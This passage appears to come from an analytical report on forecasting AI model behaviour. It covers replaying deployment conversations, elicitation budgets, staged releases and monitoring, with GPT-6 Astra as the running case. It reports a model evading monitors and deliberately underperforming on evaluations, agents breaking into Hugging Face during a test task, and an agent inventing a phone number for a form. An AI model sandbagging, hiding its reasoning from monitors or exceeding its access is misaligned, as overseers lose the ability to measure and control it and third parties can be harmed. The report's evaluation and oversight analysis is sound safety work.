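Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can find something nobody was looking for. It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations during the period, and their automated audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release. They established this in hindsight, for one fairly common behaviour, and call the evidence limited.

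For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour is nearly certain to appear ten times only if it would appear about 20 times on average in a sample that size, so the audit could reliably detect only behaviours that occur at least once in 35,000 replies. If a single model had handled all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts in 2025, a behaviour that occurred at that rate would have appeared about 70,000 times a day.

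### Conversations that do not look like tests

Replay has a clear advantage when models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of records in every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Most of these judgements seemed to result from obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Replay therefore removes one of the main reasons why hit rates might differ between tests and real use.

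Realism is harder to maintain when a model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. OpenAI instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding sessions. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

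OpenAI has continued to use such simulations, including for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a general caution that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Tasks set by OpenAI's own staff are also unrepresentative of what the public will ask for.

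### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators don't have a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether these evaluators could use WildChat instead, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Researchers built it by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. Williams's team regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

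Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. For misaligned behaviours, the average error was 3.1 when the grader couldn't see the reasoning and 2.5 when it could, though this difference could be due to chance.

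This is useful for an auditor who would otherwise have no evidence, but a method that is right 64% of the time can't support strong conclusions on its own. It may also work better for OpenAI's models, because WildChat consists of conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT, and nobody has shown that it predicts other companies' models equally well. Chats from 2023 also contain few of the long, tool-based tasks that people now give to agents.

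### What a forecast can't reach

Each of these methods needs a keyword, judge or grader to recognise the behaviour. In deployment simulation, the same grader measures both the forecast and the outcome, so anything it misses is absent from both, and the forecast can still look accurate. False alarms also matter when a behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce 10 false cases per 100,000 replies, more than twice the measured rate of extremist content or unsafe replies about self-harm in GPT-5.4.

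The graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to.

Sample size sets another limit. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of 1 million is

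1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

So the simulation would miss the failure about nine times out of ten. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing it even once would take about 30 million conversations. In real use, if the average conversation has ten prompts, 2.5 billion prompts a day make 250 million conversations, and the failure would happen about 25 times a day.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also criticises deployment simulation for losing resolution as events become rare. It proposes a way to estimate the probabilities of rare events and identify the riskiest prompts without access to the model's internals. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, which is importance sampling applied to users' messages instead of the model's replies. The developer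 needs some idea of which conversations are risky, so this method helps most with failures that somebody has already imagined.

The methods also depend on future use resembling past use, and a new capability is one of the things most likely to change how people use a model. People stop asking for what a model can't do. If the old model failed to read obsolete shorthand, family historians would have given up after a few attempts, and their letters would rarely appear in its conversations. None would have appeared in OpenAI's study, because the researchers had to leave out every conversation with an attached file. New tools create a similar gap, since old messages contain no requests that depend on them.

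Replay also tests only one new reply at a time. Some of the sampled conversations are long, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If a new model drifted into strange behaviour over many exchanges, as Bing's chatbot did, a single reply might not show it. In early experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, although those forecasts were about behaviours already on its list.

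OpenAI's audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour rather than new abilities, but the company notes that the technique could measure any property of a model in use. For instance, a developer could search for requests that the old model failed and the new one fulfils. This would reveal unlisted capabilities that users had already asked for, but not those that nobody had thought to request or that depend on tools or prompting methods users have yet to invent.

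## Deciding how much elicitation is enough

An evaluator who sees a model fail a test can always change the prompt, add a tool or pay for another attempt. Users will do all of these after release, so a failure on the first try is weak evidence of what they will find. But evaluators have limited time and money, so they eventually have to stop and report a result.

### What each side can bring

A developer's own evaluators can use methods that most users can't. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a task. They can test a version that has not learned to refuse requests, so that refusals don't hide an ability. They can also examine or alter the model's internal activity. Outside evaluators often can't do these things, as the Alignment Research Center found with GPT-4.

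Users bring time, professional knowledge and private data. An engineer can spot the step where a calculation goes wrong and tell the model to redo it. A company can supply ten years of its own records. Users also build new scaffolds and try them on models whose pre-release tests ended months earlier. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can also fine-tune it and remove its refusals, so evaluators have little advantage beyond earlier access.

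*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much such techniques add. A technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is how many times as much computing power it would take to train a model that reached the same score without the technique. Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. For example, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. Fine-tuning for such techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

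Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers have since built some of the techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, into their models. But more recent measurements show the elicitation gap can still be very large.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, and it scores higher if it uses fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. (ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, is not the Alignment Research Center.) In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the history when it gets long.

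| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% (about $26,000) | 98.6% (about $17,000) |
| High | 54.8% (about $41,000) | 99.9% (about $19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% (about $38,000) | 98.0% (about $21,000) |
| None | 35.2% (about $50,000) | 96.7% (about $23,000) |

The harness mattered much more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and it cost less. Scores in the Standard harness didn't rise steadily with effort, so an evaluator who tried only "none" and "low" would have concluded that reasoning made the model worse.

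OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

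OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference with Astra. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapter is useful for showing what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapter better predicts what users will find, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent.

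Outsiders can build harnesses too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for agents, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The claim comes from a vendor advertising its product, and the comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games. If it holds up, anyone with access to Opus 5 could have reached the higher score with free software.

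### What a larger budget buys

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports how scores rise when a model can use more tokens, the word pieces it reads and writes. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, because some budgets grew much more than others.

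| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
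| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they ran out of tokens, although the fourth column shows almost no change over a budget increase of about a third. HealthBench scores really were flat. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. An evaluator who keeps last year's budget for this year's model may therefore miss more than before.

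The results also depend on whether the model gets feedback when an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Some users can easily get this feedback. A programmer can run the code, and someone breaking into a computer network can tell whether the attempt worked. A patient who asks for a diagnosis has no such check and may not be able to tell which of several answers is right.

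Adamczewski and Bloom's test on open Erdős problems shows how a larger budget can change the result on very hard tasks. The limit was $300 per problem, but OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so they metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. The extra money let Astra solve a third problem, for $405, but they left that solution out of the official score of two.

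Going by the totals in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved two problems in the benchmark run at a cost of about $10,000 each. With later attempts included, it solved five at more than $44,000 each. Nearly doubling the budget added one problem, and most of the other spending added only two more. This measure is crude because some of the money went on solving the same problems again and the set-up varied between attempts.

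A larger budget doesn't help an agent that stops too soon. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their abilities into tools that handle large workloads with little compute, with a limit of 5 million tokens. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent stopped on its own. One agent answered 49 items from a workload of millions, wrongly concluded that there were no more, and stopped with almost all of its budget left. Removing the limit helped some agents substantially, but most still fell short for other reasons.

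### Looking for capabilities nobody has listed

A larger budget improves only the tests that somebody has thought of. Evaluators can widen the search by having a model invent new tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), a "scientist" model looks at a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind of task, with instructions and a way to score the answer. It discards proposals that are too similar to existing tasks. The model under test, called the "subject", attempts the rest, and the results go into an archive that guides later proposals.

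With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, ranging from logic puzzles to legal interpretation, at about $0.10 each. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. At the end of the run, about 20% of proposals still counted as new. That resembles a discovery probability of 20%, although it depends on what the scientist model classifies as new.

The automated grades are less convincing. Lu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.86 for agreement with human judges. F1 combines the share of answers passed by the automated judge that were correct with the share of correct answers that it passed. But people judged 78.6% of the answers correct, so a judge that passed everything would have scored about 0.88. The automated judge caught only about a fifth of the wrong answers, and it agreed with people least on very difficult tasks. The method is therefore better for suggesting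 what to test than for establishing what a model can do.

It is also limited to tasks that the scientist model thinks to propose. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it found 2,873 new tasks, many of a kind that GPT-4o had not proposed. Using several scientists should help, as new searchers do in bug bounties, but they would still lack the materials that users bring, such as a box of old letters in shorthand. The experiments also used only text tasks with a single reply.

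In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) run a few long tasks in the real world and read the records closely. They let people help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Hundreds of short tests measure average performance, but an evaluator who wants to know the most an agent can do may learn more from one well-supported attempt.

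In the first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple accepted it ten days later. The agent needed human help five times, but only once because of its own mistake, when it lost track of its login details. The run cost about $1,000. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

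The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. A test that recorded only whether Apple accepted the app would have missed both.

One success proves that the agent can do the task, but by the usual 95% standard its true success rate could be anywhere above 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models and are hard to repeat. The tests are also expensive. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Evaluators can therefore afford only a few tests, and they still have to choose the tasks.

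### Setting the effort in advance

Evaluators should base how hard they try to elicit a listed capability on the strongest user they can plausibly expect. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes tiers of attacker. A test for the basic tier might use only prompts that get round refusals, while one for experts could include fine-tuning, systematic improvement of prompts and scaffolds. Evaluators would commit publicly to a tier and its methods before testing, since otherwise they may choose whichever attacker their budget covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy half marks on this point. The policy listed fine-tuning, prompting and tools, but gave no evidence that these would match an attacker's efforts.

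The next step is to match that user's tools and budget. ARC-AGI-3 shows what can go wrong with the tools, and the Erdős test shows how a mistaken price can change the budget. Evaluators also need to consider how many such users there are. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill and motive for a particular attack and will each make one serious attempt, and evaluators make 60 similar attempts without success. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 5%, which would mean 50 successful attacks. To lower that limit to one successful attack, evaluators would need 3,000 attempts with no successes, which would cost $900,000 at $300 each. A cheaper solution is to give the model advantages the attackers won't have, such as fine-tuning or hints, so that each failure is stronger evidence that the attackers would fail too.

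Evaluators should then plot the results against effort on a logarithmic scale, because a single score can't show whether the model was still improving. But a curve can also flatten because of how the test works. On HealthBench, scores levelled off within the usual budget, yet McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit answers raised the pass rate by 14 points. An evaluator who allowed only one answer would probably have seen the curve flatten at a lower score.

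A stopping rule says how flat is flat enough. McFadyen and colleagues describe remaining growth as weak if the score is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log10(2)

Since log10(2) is about 0.3, a rise from 40.0% to 40.2% over the last doubling of the budget gives a growth rate of 0.7 percentage points per tenfold increase, and the evaluator could stop. A rise to 41% gives 3.3, and testing should continue. The formula was used only to describe curves, and it has two weaknesses as a stopping rule. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one extra success adds 0.2 points, so a single lucky run can change whether the evaluator stops. A model that fails every time also has a flat curve, even if a slightly larger budget would bring its first success. Evaluators should therefore stop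 only when the curve is flat and they have used at least as large a budget as the user they chose. They can stop sooner if the model reaches the level that would trigger safeguards, since more testing would not change the decision to apply them.

Evaluators should write down this rule before they see any results, because a team under pressure to release will find it easy to call a curve flat. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends also setting in advance the level at which a capability counts as dangerous, because disputes do more harm at the final assessment than at the design stage.

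Even a careful test covers only the techniques that exist at the time. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means adding safeguards at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. One way to set its size is to retest an older model with the best current methods. If that model scored 20% at release and scores 35% now, the gain is 15 points, so a developer that considers 50% dangerous could add safeguards once its next model scores 35%. But a buffer based on a typical past gain would be too small for a case like ARC-AGI-3, where a change of harness added 37 points. Results can also become outdated quickly. Of the 68 problems on Adamczewski and Bloom's list, all open in August 2026, 17 had been solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone using any method, so it doesn't show how many more Astra could have solved with extra effort.

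Finally, evaluators should publish each score with the model version, date, harness, tools, budget, number of attempts and any human help. When Astra came out, news reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made the same comparison. Academic papers often leave out these details too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published evaluations, found that only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, and 18.4% of full papers gave the date of testing. Developers may have good reason to withhold a prompt that elicits something dangerous, but they can still publish the budget and the number of attempts.

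### If more effort always finds more

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says there is no clear point at which to stop elicitation, because there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. Evaluators could try harder than any attacker probably would, but the paper says this is likely to be too cautious and a poor use of effort. It concludes that how much elicitation is appropriate "remains an open question".

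More elicitation effort doesn't always reveal more capability, as HealthBench and the agents that gave up early show. But a plateau in scores can't prove that no better method exists, so the objection that evaluators will never know the most a model can do is correct.

To make a release decision, the developer only needs to know whether particular people could do particular harm at a cost they would accept. If a task takes $44,000 of computing per success, most hobbyists can't afford it, but a government can. The developer's choice of which attackers to worry about determines the elicitation budget, and others can dispute that choice. The stopping point is then no more arbitrary than the choice of attacker, which is a judgement about risk.

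The harder problem is that users build on each other's work. One person may spend months on a scaffold and publish it, after which everyone else can use it with almost no effort. AI Dungeon players' method for getting GPT-3 to do arithmetic spread this way. Evaluators who only match the effort of one strong user will therefore underestimate what an ordinary user can do a year later with other people's work. No buffer can reliably cover this, because nobody knows how good the next scaffold will be, so developers should retest released models when a much better scaffold appears.

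## Staging a release so that discovery comes before wide exposure

Users will find capabilities that evaluators missed, however hard the evaluators try. In a staged release, a small group of users starts the search, while the model can harm few people and the developer can still stop the rollout.

### A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses

Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million uses, and its developer plans stages of 10,000, 1 million and 100 million uses. If uses are independent, the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once in a stage of n uses is

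1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n

This gives 1% for the first stage, 63% for the second and nearly 100% for the third. The table adds r, the share of occurrences that someone recognises and reports.

| Stage | Chance that it occurs during the stage | Chance of a report by the end of the stage, r = 1 in 100 | Same, r = 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 uses | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 million uses | 63% | 1% | 9.6% |
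| 100 million uses | nearly 100% | 64% | nearly 100% |

If one occurrence in a hundred leads to a report, the developer has about a 1% chance of knowing about the behaviour by the end of the second stage. The developer will almost certainly go on to the third stage, which will produce about 100 occurrences and, on average, one report. In 2025 ChatGPT received 100 million prompts in about an hour.

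Raising the reporting rate r tenfold improves the chance of a report as much as making the stage ten times larger, without the extra harm. On average, the behaviour occurs 1/r times up to and including the first report, however rare it is and however the developer divides up the release. That is 100 times if r is 1 in 100, and 10 times if r is 1 in 10.

Stage size matters more after the report arrives. If the developer needs three days to confirm the problem and withdraw the model, the behaviour will occur about three more times at a million uses a day, but about 3,000 more times at a billion.

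### GPT-2, released by size

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 made staged release well known. The model could write several paragraphs of plausible text, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In February it published a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion, as well as the training data and training code. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

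OpenAI used the nine months to watch for misuse and work with outside researchers. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which it considered too low to rely on alone. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this was weak reassurance because people who use a model to write propaganda have no reason to tell its developer.

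The stages also limited the model's size rather than the number of people who could use it. Anyone could download the small version on the first day, but early users could not have found in it an ability that appears only at a larger size, as GPT-3's arithmetic largely did. OpenAI also couldn't take back what people had downloaded or keep others from catching up. In August, two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy.

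### GPT-6 Astra, released by customer and function

Companies that run a model on their own servers can restrict who uses it and what for. OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. This means that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test on recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

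OpenAI therefore already knew about the most worrying capability, and used the staging mainly to control it.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Selected organisations | Basic tasks only, except for a few alpha testers |
| 4 September | Business and Pro customers | Basic tasks only |
| Some days later | Plus subscribers, gradually | Basic tasks only |
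| 5 November | More organisations and individual security researchers | Wider defensive work |

*OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that the second step came a day after the first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* reports that Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, got access within days, but only in ChatGPT Work and Codex, not in ordinary chat. OpenAI had announced no plans for free users at that point.

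A day is very little time to learn from users. The short first stage also had a commercial purpose. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it would let the company add computing capacity for "a very large model". The wait still annoyed some users, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

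OpenAI moved much more slowly on cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported before the launch that the alpha testers with full access were people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Everyone else got a version that would review code for security and fix flaws, but would refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, code that shows an attacker could use a flaw. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to loosen these limits "in the coming weeks" through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals.

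Nine weeks later, on 5 November, OpenAI was still widening early access through Daybreak Blue, the programme's defensive tier, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). That day it also released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. The model went first to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for work such as simulated attacks, and by default their requests have to come from approved networks.

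### Choosing whom to admit and for how long

The best early users would be as varied as the public and as careful at reporting as professional testers, but few groups are both. Suppose the one-in-a-million behaviour arises only with photographs of old letters, and security professionals send such photographs a hundredth as often as the public does. A million uses by these professionals would have only about a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, compared with 63% for a million uses by the public, so even careful reporters would probably have nothing to report.

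A developer can get round this by admitting two groups at once. A random sample of ordinary customers shows how often things go wrong in normal use, while specialists bring materials and equipment that the developer lacks. The industrial security firm Dragos, for example, tested a model on a mock power plant. With almost no guidance, the model found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software that manages data for protective relays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

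A stage needs both enough uses and enough days. Suppose a developer expects a billion uses a day after full release and will accept at most 100 daily occurrences of a behaviour, a hit rate of 1 in 10 million. With r at 1 in 10, by the rule of three, the stage must run for 300 million uses without a report. At exactly that hit rate, the behaviour would occur about 30 times during the stage. That might be acceptable for rude replies but not for successful attacks on hospitals, so for the worst harms a developer has to rely on elicitation and safeguards.

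A popular service could reach 300 million uses in a few hours, but those uses would be only people's first attempts. Some tasks take days, and users need time to learn what a model is good for. Bing's declarations of love, for example, took about a week to become public.

### What to log, when to stop and how to withdraw

For each use, the developer needs to log the model version, the tools, the safeguards in force and the whole conversation, since some failures only appear over many exchanges. It also needs to count all uses, including the uneventful ones, because ten reports from a thousand uses are much more worrying than ten from a billion.

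Software can detect some behaviours before a user complains. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. They raise r for the behaviours they can detect, but when testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

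Privacy also limits logging. Some business customers can use Astra under Zero Data Retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI does not store their prompts or the replies. This is reasonable for a law firm or a hospital, but it means OpenAI can't study those conversations later. OpenAI has been testing a system meant to strengthen safety monitoring while keeping customers' data private.

Before the first stage, the developer should decide what would stop the release from expanding. One confirmed case of a severe harm might be enough, while a common fault might have to exceed a set rate. In *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview*, OpenAI describes its safeguards in detail but names no result that would have halted the rollout between stages. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does specify who decides about safeguards. A group of company leaders recommends them, OpenAI's leadership can accept or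 reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

To withdraw a model quickly, a developer has to keep the previous version running and make sure customers can switch back to it. Often it can do something less drastic, such as turning off one tool. Astra's monitors can interrupt a single task. In ChatGPT or Codex, they may prompt the user to review the action. For customers who connect their own software, the task stops. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. None of these measures undoes harm that has already happened or retrieves code a user has saved.

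### What safeguards hide

Safeguards protect people during a stage, but they also limit what users can discover. If Astra refuses to write an exploit, its users can't find out how good an exploit it would have written. A month without worrying discoveries in the restricted version is therefore almost no evidence about the unrestricted one. When the developer relaxes a safeguard, discovery starts again for every use that it now allows, even if the model is a year old and has had a billion users. Developers should treat each relaxation as a new release with its own stages, as OpenAI has partly done with Daybreak.

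The same problem arises when someone gets round a safeguard. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement. But if an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of success on each attempt, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals. Still, the early stages of a release leave out the people most likely to reach the hidden capabilities.

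### Finding failures in users' reactions

Most users who get a bad answer never file a report, but many of them show their annoyance in the conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions. Language models search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. They then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, quote the evidence and rate the problem's severity from 0 to 7. Finally, they group similar cases to show recurring problems. OpenAI uses only conversations from people whose settings allow it.

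One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and it wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The user ran the code and lost all their data. A grader that saw only the code would have had trouble recognising the mistake, which became clear only when the user complained. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on something in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

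Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore a useful but fairly weak signal. If, for example, mood worsened in 10% of conversations, they would include about 18% of all conversations with violations. In the other 82%, the user's mood would not have worsened.

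The judges also noticed known differences between models without being told what to look for. For example, they found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o, which matched social media complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. Sheahan reasonably treats this as a check that the judges notice real differences, though it doesn't show how many unknown problems they would miss.

More capable judges did better on a test set labelled by human experts, with GPT-5 ahead of the older models o3 and o1. But the test set contained a higher share of problems than real traffic does, which makes false alarms look like less of a problem. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good conversations. If 30% of conversations contain a failure, about 94% of its flags are correct. If only one in 1,000 contains a failure, about 4% of its flags are correct, and people have to sort through the false alarms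 to find them.

Even so, the method could make early stages much more informative. If it raised r from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, the chance of learning about the one-in-a-million behaviour by the end of the second stage would rise from 1% to 18%.

It is less suited to finding new capabilities, because users, including criminals, are pleased when they get something surprisingly good. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judges did flag one conversation in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. They noticed it only because the message described the sender's distress, which they mistook for a sign that the user was upset.

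### Objections to learning from live users

**Users bear the risk of the test.** Early users may not know that they are taking part in one. A developer can address this by telling them what is uncertain and making participation optional. Astra was off by default for large organisations at launch, so an administrator had to turn it on. But users' consent does not protect third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack, who never agreed to take part.

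Keeping a model in the laboratory does not fully protect outsiders either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on a task in OpenAI's own test environment. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this. Staging a release is also safer for the public than releasing the model to everyone at once, although that comparison assumes the developer should release it at all.

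People who discover how to use a model for fraud or hacking almost never report it voluntarily. Early stages with vetted customers include few such people, so finding no misuse during those stages is weak evidence of what they will do later. Monitoring and identity checks help, but monitors mostly catch misuse that somebody has already thought of. Developers therefore need evaluators to play the attacker before each stage.

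**A developer cannot recall a model's weights (its parameters) once people have downloaded them.** Before publishing the weights, it can run the model on its own servers, in stages, and learn from ordinary use. But users of the hosted version can't do everything that people with the weights can, so evaluators have to test fine-tuned versions separately. Publishing the weights warrants a stricter standard than the earlier stages because there is no later stage in which to correct a mistake.

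**Delaying wide release also delays its benefits, including defensive ones.** OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use openly available models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

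Delaying wide release can also delay considerable benefits for defenders. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity, even though Mozilla had already used several generations of AI models to make the browser more secure. Such flaws exist whether or not defenders have the model, and any delay gives attackers more time to find them. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that, under restricted access, the EU's cybersecurity agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and Poland's CERT Polska found six in a router operating system. OpenAI doesn't say which of its models they used.

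The best reply is to put defenders in the first stage, so that they can fix flaws before the capability spreads. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues for this, and Google and Anthropic also give vetted defenders special access. This works only if vetting is quick and open to more than large organisations, since a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the model as much as a bank does.

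## Judging a claim that a new version is equivalent to the old

Developers update their models often, and few will want to repeat every evaluation and release stage for each update. A developer may instead claim that the new version is equivalent to the old one within a stated margin. Testing can support this claim for the behaviours compared, but the new version still lacks the old one's record of use.

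### Failing to find a difference

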